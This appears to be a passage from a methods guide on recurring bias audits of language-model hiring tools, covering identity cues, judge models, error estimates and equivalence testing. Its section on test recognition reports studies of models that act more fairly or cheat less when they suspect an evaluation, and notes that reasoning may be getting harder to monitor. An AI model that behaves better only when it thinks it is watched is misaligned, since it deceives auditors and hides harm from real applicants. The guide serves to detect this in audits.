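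Instructions about guessing also affect the results. Tonneau and colleagues told the models to make a best guess even from weak signals, while the prompt in *DAIQ* (2025), a study of what models infer from users' questions, requires the answer "Unknown" unless the text contains concrete evidence. Rates from the two methods are therefore not comparable. Some models also avoid the question. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which used a language model to test whether redacted police reports still revealed the arrested person's race, notes that most of the models it tried were reluctant to assign strong probabilities for or against any group. The auditor should count refusals separately, so that a more cautious model isn't mistaken for one that recognises fewer names.

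Even a carefully worded check is only a self-report. It records how a model answers a question about race, which may differ from what affects a score when the question isn't asked. The check would have missed OLMo's response to dialect.

A model that recognises race less often can also show more bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested whether models linked negative words with "black" or "white". An unbiased model would choose each half the time. A base model chose "black" 64.1% of the time. After alignment, which trains a model to behave acceptably, it chose "black" 91.4% of the time, apparently because it read the ambiguous words as colours, which did not trigger its caution about race. When names in the prompts made race clear, aligned models chose "black" 38.5% of the time.

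Even if a model recognises groups from names equally well in two audits, its bias may have changed between them. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. This reduced its stereotypes about race, gender and professions but left its ability to recognise groups from names intact. A provider could make a similar change between two audits, and a check of name recognition would not detect it.

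The auditor can use the check to help explain why a gap changed, but not to correct the gap. Dividing June's gap of 2.4 points by the recognition rate of 48% gives the penalty of 5 points only if the name affects the score solely through inferred race. This division is impossible for OLMo with dialect, because the recognition rate is zero.

### One number or a result for each cue

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each, along with the range across cues, instead of a single pooled figure. But regulators usually want one number per group, like the impact ratio that New York City prescribes for hiring tools. A regulator can set a legal limit on a single number, and the public can follow it from one audit to the next. A company with five results can also advertise the best one. Testing more cues also produces more false alarms. If a model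 has no bias and the auditor runs five independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant gap is about 23%.

Averaging the cues would satisfy the regulator but can hide exactly what the audit is looking for. In this invented example, a positive gap favours White applicants:

| Cue | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the application | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Stated label | +5.0 | +5.0 |
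| Dialect in written interview answers | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Average | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The average stays the same even though the gaps for names and dialect both grew by 0.9 points in opposite directions. The average also depends on how many versions of each cue the auditor happens to include. Adding two more lists of names would give names three fifths of the weight.

Ideally, auditors would weight each cue by how often it occurs in real requests, but few know how often applicants write in dialect or mention their race. Real people also combine cues, and the effect of Jamal's name together with his dialect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

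As a compromise, the regulator could name one main cue before the audit, choosing one that the audited system actually receives, and require results for the other cues to be reported too. The main cue would be the full name on a complete application for the employer's scoring tool, and a stored name or an earlier conversation for a chatbot with memory. The legal limit would apply to the gap for the main cue, reported under a title such as "gap by applicant's name". A large gap on any other cue would require an explanation or a follow-up test. The main cue has to stay the same between audits, because switching from names to labels would itself change the gap.

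## When the model recognises the test

A model may infer a person's race or gender from a prompt, and it may also infer that it is being tested. This second inference, *test recognition*, may change how the model answers. If the employer's model scores applicants more evenly during an audit than in daily use, the audit will understate the gap that real applicants face.

### Why a test may get a different answer

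A model can respond differently to a test without reasoning about tests. Many bias tests are public, so training data probably contains them, along with papers that explain which answers are fair. A model may memorise the leaked prompts, and it may also learn that prompts in this style usually go with neutral answers. Later training can strengthen this habit if people reward answers that seem socially acceptable. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) compare this with image classifiers that learned to identify birds by the water or land behind them.

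Models that reason before they answer can also explicitly consider whether they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces reports of this back to Claude 3 Opus, which wrote during a task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to check whether it was paying attention. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end.

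The hiring audit sends each application in a separate request, so the model can't compare it with the matching one that differs only in the applicant's identity. But a line such as "The applicant is a Black man" rarely appears in real applications, and researchers have reused names like Lakisha and Jamal since 2004. Such a line or name could make even a single application look like part of a bias test.

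### Wording that resembles a bias test

Gao and Kreiss tested whether such wording affects measurements of gender bias. They gave models a person's physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded how likely the models were to refer to the person as "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender.

In the word-association task, for example, the plainest prompt was an unfinished sentence about the word that comes to mind on hearing "long hair". A second version asked for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a word. A third turned the sentence into a question that required an answer, and a fourth made both changes. The other tasks were free continuation, multiple choice and filling in a blank. The last two don't work without instructions, so in those tasks the researchers could vary only whether the prompt mentioned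 gender. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models from the Phi, Mistral, Llama, Vicuna and Qwen families.

To compare two versions of a prompt, they added up the changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the total:

Difference = ½ × Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

Here P₁(g) and P₂(g) are the shares of pronoun g under the two versions. Suppose the plain prompt gives 60% "he", 30% "she" and 10% "they", and the test-like prompt gives 30%, 30% and 40%. The difference is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, which is the share that moved from "he" to "they". A value of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two versions have no pronouns in common.

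Most models averaged about 0.5. Gao and Kreiss interpret this as a changed pronoun in roughly half of cases, but the average could also be 0.5 if every prompt shifted halfway. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect (about 0.6) than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where it had hardly any effect.

Test-like wording consistently made "they" more common and "he" less common, while the result for "she" varied by model. Only 1.5% of the texts that used "they" for the person went on to state a gender, so the models weren't just postponing the choice. Gao and Kreiss also reworded the prompts of two published bias tests to make gender more prominent. The bias scores changed significantly, and some reversed direction.

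These results show that wording matters, but they are weaker evidence that models recognise tests. Asking for a gendered pronoun is a different request from asking for a word, so a model could reasonably answer differently even if nothing about the prompt suggests a test. Gao and Kreiss write that their results do not require "evaluation awareness" and could come from ordinary statistical learning.

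### Telling a model that it is being tested

A more direct experiment keeps the task the same and adds a sentence saying that it is a test. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value Leakage*, a study of whether models' own values distort their answers. The study doesn't measure bias between demographic groups, but the same method would work for that.

The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet: if the estimate came out above a threshold, the user would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In half of the prompts, the good cause required an estimate below the threshold. The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without a bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. The bias score is

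Bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates led to the good donation. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, so 58% of its estimates did.

The researchers repeated the experiment on some of the models, but opened each prompt with a sentence identifying it as part of a model evaluation. This reduced the bias of almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.7's bias fell nearly to zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's became negative, meaning its estimates tended to favour the bad cause.

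Betley and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that their main findings show bias only because the models had silently recognised the artificial bet as a test. If the models had already recognised the test, telling them about it should have changed nothing. This argument works against the claim that the models recognised every prompt, but they may still have recognised some. The effect of telling them suggests that recognising some prompts would have made the measured bias too low.

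The sentence may also have worked partly as an instruction to be careful. In a separate experiment on Claude models, adding "Don't give a biased answer" reduced the bias of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7. The standard instructions of Anthropic's chat product cut the bias of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half. A drop in bias after a prompt change therefore does not by itself show that the model recognised a test.

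OpenAI researchers found a different pattern in AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real work. All six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

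If the same holds for bias audits, a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. A stated race label makes the purpose easy to guess, while a full application with a name could look like a test of how well the model judges sales experience. Hsu and Arnesen's results also mean that auditors can't assume a model always looks better when it recognises a test.

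### How often models suspect a test

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can identify tests when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from an evaluation. They calculated the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

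On some of the benchmarks, three leading models answered "evaluation" more than 83% of the time on average. Li and colleagues treat such results as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider the possibility. The models also produced false positives in a side experiment, where about half of the answers were "evaluation" for transcripts based on real coding sessions.

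When researchers don't ask a model directly whether it suspects a test, they have to look for signs that it does. Anthropic counts an audit transcript only if signs inside the model indicate that treating the situation as a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

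All these figures come from other kinds of evaluation, mainly of ability, safety and alignment. A model may be far less likely to recognise a test in a job application that looks like thousands of others than in a staged ethical dilemma, so an auditor can't use 43% as the rate for a hiring audit. The increase from older to newer models is more relevant, because a recurring audit compares older models with newer ones.

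### A smaller gap with no benefit to applicants

Suppose the employer's model favours White applicants by 10 points when it doesn't recognise a test and by 2 points when it does. If q is the share of pairs that it recognises, the audit measures

D = (1 − q) × 10 + q × 2

In March, the model recognises 30% of the pairs as tests, so the measured gap is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. An update raises recognition to 80%, and in June the measured gap is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points, less than half the March figure. Real applicants still face a gap of 10 points if the model doesn't mistake their applications for tests.

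A genuine improvement could produce the same June result:

| | March | June, with more recognition | June, with a fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs recognised | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Gap when not recognised | 10 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Gap when recognised | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Measured gap | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

An update can also change the measured gap while the recognition rate stays the same, by changing how the model behaves once it recognises a test. A small experiment suggests that this can happen between neighbouring versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The blogger describes the work as very tentative, and the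 comparison covers a single task.

The example also assumes that the model recognises both versions of a pair as a test or neither. In practice, it may recognise one version more often than the other. Suppose the model recognises the test in 60% of prompts with Black names and 40% of those with White names, and adds 5 points to the applicant's score each time. The audit then finds an average gap of 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 1 point in favour of Black applicants, even if the model otherwise treats both groups alike.

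### Making an audit harder to recognise

The auditor can start by removing anything that ordinary requests don't contain. For the employer, this means sending complete applications with the hiring software's own instructions and format, and using a name instead of a race label. A scoring tool always receives instructions, so an audit without them would be less realistic, although Gao and Kreiss advise against prompts with many instructions. Gao and Kreiss also suggest filler items, the unrelated questions that psychologists use to hide the purpose of a study. Fillers work on people because each person sees the whole questionnaire, but they could only affect a model that handles every request separately if the auditor put them in the same request as the application.

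Audit prompts are most realistic when they are copied from real traffic. The employer could copy some applications on the day they arrive, change the names and send the copies through the same software, though reusing applicants' data raises privacy problems. The model may still classify some of the copies as tests, just as the models in Li and colleagues' experiment misclassified real coding sessions. This doesn't distort the audit if the model classifies the original applications as tests equally often, because any change in its behaviour then affects real applicants in the same way. Outside auditors usually have to build their prompts from public data, which Li and colleagues call only a proxy for a provider's real traffic.

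An auditor can also measure how much recognition affects the gap by sending every pair twice, once as usual and once with a sentence saying that it is part of an evaluation. In the example, if the model believes the sentence, adding it would reduce the gap to 2 points in both months, a drop of 5.6 points in March and 1.6 in June. A shrinking effect like this is a warning that the model may already recognise more of the ordinary pairs as tests.

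It is only a warning, because the fairer model in the table would give the same four results. If the sentence has no effect, either recognition doesn't change the model's answers or the model had already recognised every pair. The auditor should also try a neutral sentence of similar length, to check whether extra text alone changes the answers. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, it would make sense to add a version that names the purpose of the test. Each extra version adds another full set of requests to the audit.

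Recognition rates could help tell the two explanations apart, and Li and colleagues recommend publishing them alongside test results. But the rates are hard to measure on a deployed model. Betley and colleagues found signs of test recognition in 2.6% of the summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and in 5.1% of the full reasoning, which customers normally can't see. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so even the full reasoning gives only a minimum rate. Written reasoning may also become less useful for measuring recognition. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), testing before release indicates that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

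Asking the model in a separate request avoids this problem, but the answer depends heavily on the question. Li and colleagues almost never got the answer "evaluation" from GPT-5.4 when they asked about the motivation behind certain transcripts, but they got it more than 89% of the time when they asked about the origin of the same transcripts. An auditor who changed the question between March and June could accidentally create a large rise in measured recognition. Keeping the question fixed can also cause problems, since a question that works well for one model can work poorly for its successor.

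Even an accurate recognition rate doesn't show how recognition affects the scores. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but little about how its behaviour changed as a result. A hiring auditor can compare the same applications with and without the evaluation sentence, and should report the sentence's effect together with the recognition rate. Comparing the gap in pairs where the model mentioned a test with the gap in the rest could be misleading, because the model may be more suspicious of certain applications, such as those with unusual names or very tidy work histories, and these may have different gaps for other reasons.

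## Scoring answers and separating change from noise

A group gap is an average of numbers, so the auditor has to turn every answer into a number before calculating the gap. The auditor also needs to know how much the gap can change by chance.

### Numbers, decisions, refusals and text

The auditor can use the scores from the employer's model directly, but some scores can't reveal bias. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the auditors gave four models descriptions of patients that included each patient's own pain rating, then asked how severe the pain really was. Two models repeated the patient's rating every time, and the other two repeated it in 83% and 61% of answers. A copied rating is the same whatever the patient's race, so the auditors removed the ratings before the main tests.

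Scores close to a limit cause a similar problem. The auditors tested 17 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, on a published set of pain cases. Nine configurations offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another group to be offered one more often.

Yes-or-no outcomes suit some decisions better than others. Morla and colleagues had models decide whether to escalate emergency patients, but a clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage assigns priorities and doesn't reject anyone. Experts agreed with the intended answers in 67% of the triage cases, compared with 88% in hiring and 92% in lending.

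Auditors of yes-or-no decisions often report a *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. But chance also causes flips. *Instability Floors* (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases through a clinical AI agent ten times each, and the agent's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution about controlled substances (17.9%).

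A model can treat names differently and still have a flip rate close to this noise floor, because a gap in approval rates adds only its square to the flip rate. Suppose a model approves an application 50% of the time with a White name and 40% of the time with a Black name. Two runs with the White name disagree 50% of the time and two with the Black name 48% of the time, so the floor is their average, 49%. The White and Black versions disagree in 50% of pairs, so a gap of 10 percentage points raises the flip rate by only 1 point (0.1² = 0.01). The direction of the flips shows the gap clearly, since only the White version is approved in 30% of pairs and only the Black version in 20%. *Instability Floors* therefore recommends a paired test that takes direction into account.

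The format of the question also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran started from a charitable-aid benchmark in which the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In new tests on hiring, lending and medical triage, the rating advantage was about half the published size, and for hiring they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one. The models also favoured the first candidate on the list, and this preference was as large as any demographic effect measured. An auditor who uses rankings should therefore vary the order of the candidates, and should not switch between rating and ranking from one quarter to the next.

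The auditor should report each group's refusal rate next to the gap in scores, because refusals can distort the gap. Suppose both versions of the employer's applications would average 70 points, but the model refuses to score a tenth of those with Black names. If the refused applications would have averaged 50, the remaining ones average 72.2, and Black applicants appear to be 2.2 points ahead. Comparing only complete pairs brings the gap back to zero, but it doesn't show that one in ten Black applicants got no score. The pain audit had only 70 unusable answers out of 58,080, and its authors checked that these weren't more common for some identities than for others.

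### Judge models

Free text is the hardest outcome to score. Human raters are slow and expensive, so auditors often use a *judge model*, a language model that scores the audited model's answers. Suppose the employer's model also writes a short assessment of each applicant. The auditor sends each assessment to the judge with written criteria for scoring how favourable it is from 0 to 100. The auditor should first remove the applicant's name and pronouns, or the judge's own bias may become part of the measured gap.

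A judge can give consistent scores that still depend on how the auditor sets up the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 versions of the task, which varied in whether the model answered the two questions together, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. When they repeated one version, the labels agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Between versions, agreement fell to 0.76.

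Those differences affected the overall results. Showing tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. The share labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version of the task. For offensive language, these choices made the variance of the estimated shares 77 times as large as sampling alone would, and for hate speech 111 times. An auditor who starts sending assessments to the judge in batches in June, perhaps to save money, is running a different test from the one used in earlier rounds.

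Judges may also reward qualities the auditor doesn't want to measure, such as length. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), an automatic scorer tended to rate longer ideas as more original (a correlation of 0.35). If the employer's model writes longer assessments of White applicants, a judge that favours length could produce a gap in scores even when the content is equally favourable.

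Checking whether a judge's scores agree with human ratings can miss a preference for long answers. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, built such a preference into simulated judge scores. The scores still agreed well with simulated human ratings, and the preference showed up only when Kishore tested for length directly. A bias auditor can test for length by checking whether the gap remains among assessments of similar length.

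### When the judge changes between audits

The judge is usually a hosted model too, so its provider can update or withdraw it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The study compared five pairs of older and newer judges and found that scores shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points on a scale of 1,000. If a school had switched between the two judges with the largest shift, the next year's students would have appeared to write much worse. Calibrating both judges against essays that people had scored reduced this false decline to 0.1 points.

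A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the older one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. In a further test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

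A newer or larger judge model is not always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of another model family on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next clearly improved accuracy.

Zhang and Yang's three kinds of change would probably affect a group gap in different ways:

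| Effect of the new judge | Example | Likely effect on a group gap | Zhang and Yang's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises or lowers all scores by a similar amount | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Mostly cancels between the groups | Calibrate the scores |
| Puts the answers in a different order | Gemma 3 to 4 | May change its size or direction | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Gives nearly all answers the same score | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Shrinks it towards zero | Don't use the new judge |

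The last kind is the most dangerous for a bias audit, because a judge that can't tell answers apart makes any model look fair. A judge that uses more of the scale makes gaps look larger. If the new judge spreads its scores 1.6 times as widely as the old one, a gap of 1.5 points becomes 2.4, even though the employer's model hasn't changed.

The best protection is to keep every raw answer. When the judge changes, the auditor can then score the March and June answers with both judges. In this invented example, the employer's auditor used the old judge in March and the new one in June:

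| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in March answers | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Gap in June answers | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Change | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The gap rose by 0.3 under either judge. The published gaps, 1.5 and 2.4, differ by 0.9 because the switch of judge added the other 0.6. If the change had depended on the judge, the auditor would have to publish the change under each.

The auditor has to do this while the old judge is still available. One of Sunkavalli's judges became inaccessible partway through the study, when its provider classed it as a legacy model. Running an open-weight judge on the auditor's own computers avoids this risk.

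Answers that people have already scored provide an additional check. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current judge score a set of these answers at regular intervals. Because the answers and the human scores stay fixed, only a change in the judge can change its scores on them. In all 60 simulated runs with a real switch between two versions of Gemini, the method attributed the change to the judge. When Li instead made the judge's instructions stricter, the method correctly identified the judge as the source in 110 of 120 runs. A small set can be enough to detect large shifts. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift required about 100.

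An audit can keep the same judge and still get inaccurate scores. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same and the judge can detect at least some of the change. If the employer's judge always rates assessments of Black applicants 1 point too low, both quarterly gaps are wrong by 1 point, but the change between them is right.

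### How much uncertainty the judge adds

Most audits use a single judge and calculate the error as though no other judge were possible. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats each score as a sum of separate effects:

score = overall average + item + prompt wording + temperature + judge + combinations of these + chance

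An *item* here is one answer that needs a score. The combinations cover cases such as a judge that is strict only about certain answers. With N items, W wordings, M judges and R repeats, the variance of the average score is roughly

V(item)/N + V(wording)/W + V(judge)/M + V(item × judge)/(N × M) + … + V(chance)/(N × W × M × R)

V is the variance each source contributes, and the dots stand for the remaining combinations. Adding items reduces the terms divided by N but not V(judge)/M, so an auditor with one judge still has the full uncertainty about that judge, even with a million answers.

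Messing applied this to 141 answers from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, the safety benchmark described earlier. Three judges decided whether each answer was safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. A further 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the wording of the prompt. Chance variation between repeats contributed less than 0.5%.

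In the study's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was two to three times the usual estimate. Collecting more data can make the usual intervals less reliable. In simulations with votes from Chatbot Arena, 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and wording worked reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of them contained the average across all judges and wordings, because each interval had narrowed around the result for one judge and wording.

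For the safety test, Messing estimated that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Kishore's simulation gave a similar result for reliability, measured from 0 to 1. Five runs with one judge and one wording raised it from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

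Kaplan measured how often one scorer changed its label when it read the same reply twice, while Messing measured how much the result changed with a different judge. In Kaplan's study, the scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and Kaplan concluded that more questions would help more than a better scorer. Both findings apply to a recurring audit. A fixed judge adds little noise to the *change* in the gap, but the *size* of the gap may still depend heavily on which judge the auditor chose.

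Messing's percentages are for average safety scores and may not hold for gaps between groups. A judge that is 5 points stricter with everyone changes the average but not the gap. To measure how much the choice of judge affects a gap, the auditor can have two or three judges score the same sample of assessments and calculate the gap for each judge.

### The error in one quarter's gap

The same approach works for the other choices in an audit, including the choice of names. Suppose the auditor puts k names per group on each of n applications and sends every combination r times. The variance of the gap is

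Var(D) = 2 × V(name)/k + V(gap)/n + 2 × V(name × prompt)/(n × k) + 2 × V(noise)/(n × k × r)

V(name) measures how much average scores differ between names in the same group. V(gap) measures how much the true gap varies from one application to another. V(name × prompt) measures how much particular names score unusually high or low on particular applications, and V(noise) measures how much repeated answers to the same request differ. The factor of 2 appears where both groups contribute their own error.

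With illustrative variances of 4, 25, 16 and 100, and with 20 names per group, 100 applications and 5 repeats, the terms are

0.4 + 0.25 + 0.016 + 0.02 = 0.686

The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.83 points. Noise has by far the largest variance of the four, but it contributes little because the auditor averages it over 10,000 answers per group. The names contribute most because there are only 20 of them.

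| Names per group | Applications | Repeats | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 20,000 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | 200,000 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 100 | 5 | 40,000 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.15 |

Doubling the number of names reduces the error by almost a fifth, while using ten times as many repeats hardly reduces it. With the original budget of 20,000 requests, the auditor would do best to use 100 names per group and send each combination once, if that many suitable names exist.

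Repeats matter more when an audit has few names and prompts. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models 10 versions of a creative task, with 100 answers to each. Chance differences between answers to the same prompt made up 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. A researcher who collected only one answer per prompt could easily mistake such differences for an effect of the wording. The auditor also needs some repeats to estimate V(noise), but a small pilot is enough.

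### Counting names, not answers

Many audits get the standard error wrong by treating every answer as independent. In the first design in the table, the auditor has 10,000 pairs of answers, and the variance of a single pair is 265 (2 × 4 + 25 + 2 × 16 + 2 × 100). Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of √(265/10,000), or 0.16, about a fifth of the correct figure.

The answers aren't independent because they come in clusters. If the model is biased against the name Todd, it will probably give a lower score to all 500 applications with that name. Statisticians handle this by averaging within each cluster first, or by resampling whole clusters to see how much the result changes. The employer's auditor has two kinds of clusters, names and applications, and should resample both.

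In the pain-management audit, most of an apparent difference between groups came from one name. Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, for whom the auditors had used two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

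The cases in that audit also formed clusters. The auditors wrote six cases of their own and sent each one many times. With six independent cases, the lowest possible p-value was 0.031, which would not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The auditors therefore relied mainly on 50 published cases written by a clinician.

An auditor can legitimately treat the differences between names as part of the result, rather than as error, if they limit their conclusions to the 20 names on the list. The first term then drops out of the formula, and the standard error falls from 0.83 to 0.53. But most readers want to know about Black and White applicants in general, and for them the larger figure is the right one.

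### How small a change can an audit detect?

At the usual 5% significance level, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.83 points, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is therefore 2.3 points. It would miss a gap of 1.5 points, the size of the employer's gap in March, more than half the time.

Reusing the names as well as the applications makes a change between two quarters even easier to detect. If the model responds to each name and application as it did before, the results differ only by noise. The standard error of the change is then √(0.02 + 0.02), or 0.2 points, and the smallest reliably detectable change is about 0.6 points. With new names and applications in June, the standard error is 1.17 points and the smallest detectable change is 3.3 points. A rise of 0.9 points would be strong evidence of a change in the first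 case but very weak evidence in the second. A real update can lower the correlation between quarters, so the true standard error will often lie between these two values.

With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan's study could detect shifts of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

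A result of "no significant change" may therefore mean only that the audit was too small. To show that a gap has stayed about the same, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*, which assesses whether the change is smaller than a limit set in advance. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change and check that it lies entirely within the limit.

Suppose the employer and the auditor agree in March that a change of less than 1 point doesn't matter. By June, the gap has risen by 0.3 points. If the standard error is 0.2, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.63, and the auditor can report that the gap has stayed within the limit. If the standard error is 1.17, the interval runs from −1.6 to 2.2. The auditor has then found neither a significant change nor evidence of stability, and should say so. Equivalence tests also give a company that wants a finding of "no significant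 bias" less reason to keep the audit small. A small audit makes that finding more likely, but it will usually fail an equivalence test.

Whether a difference counts as equivalent to zero depends on the chosen limit. In the pain audit, all 574 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. The auditors considered this limit generous and tried smaller ones. On the published cases, 237 of 238 differences were also equivalent within a quarter of a point. The evidence of equivalence was weaker for opioids. In 9 of 238 comparisons, the auditors couldn't rule out a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the model offered the drug.

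An equivalence result applies only to the settings the auditor tested. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and then asked whether it would seek more resources or power than a task required. With reasoning on, it was equivalent within 3 points to a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often. If the employer's software switches reasoning off, an audit with reasoning on could miss a change of that size.

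### Many comparisons, many false alarms

False alarms from testing several identity cues also add up over a year. An auditor who makes 20 comparisons a quarter, for example across four racial groups, two genders and several kinds of job, makes 80 a year. Even if the model has no bias and never changes, the auditor should expect 80 × 0.05 = 4 significant results at the 5% level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%.

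Comparisons in real audits are rarely independent. The pain audit compared seven groups with the same White male patient, so if the answers for him were unusual by chance, all seven groups could look different. This tends to make false alarms occur together, but it doesn't reduce their expected number.

One common correction is the *Holm procedure*. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If it is, the next smallest has to be below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% per quarter, but it makes real bias harder to find. To pass the first test reliably, an effect has to be about 3.9 standard errors, instead of 2.8 without the correction. A less strict approach is to limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results that an auditor reports as significant.

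In the pain audit, 25 of 1,386 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after a false discovery rate correction across the whole study. Six remained significant under the Holm procedure, which the auditors applied to seven comparisons at a time. All six showed higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers for Black patients, the opposite of the bias found among human clinicians. The audit's overall result was null. The auditors had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

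In a recurring audit, unlike a single study, the auditor can test a surprising result again next quarter. A sensible plan is to name one or two main comparisons before the first audit and test them at the usual significance level. The auditor can treat a difference in any other comparison as a lead, and report it as a finding only if it appears again with new applications.

Checking more often makes false alarms more common. Some companies monitor a judge continuously and run a new test each time a score arrives. Li tried this repeated testing on simulated data in which nothing had changed, and it raised an alarm in 75% of cases. The auditor should either fix the test dates in advance or use methods designed for continuous checking, such as Li's.

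### Testing the audit on an unchanged model

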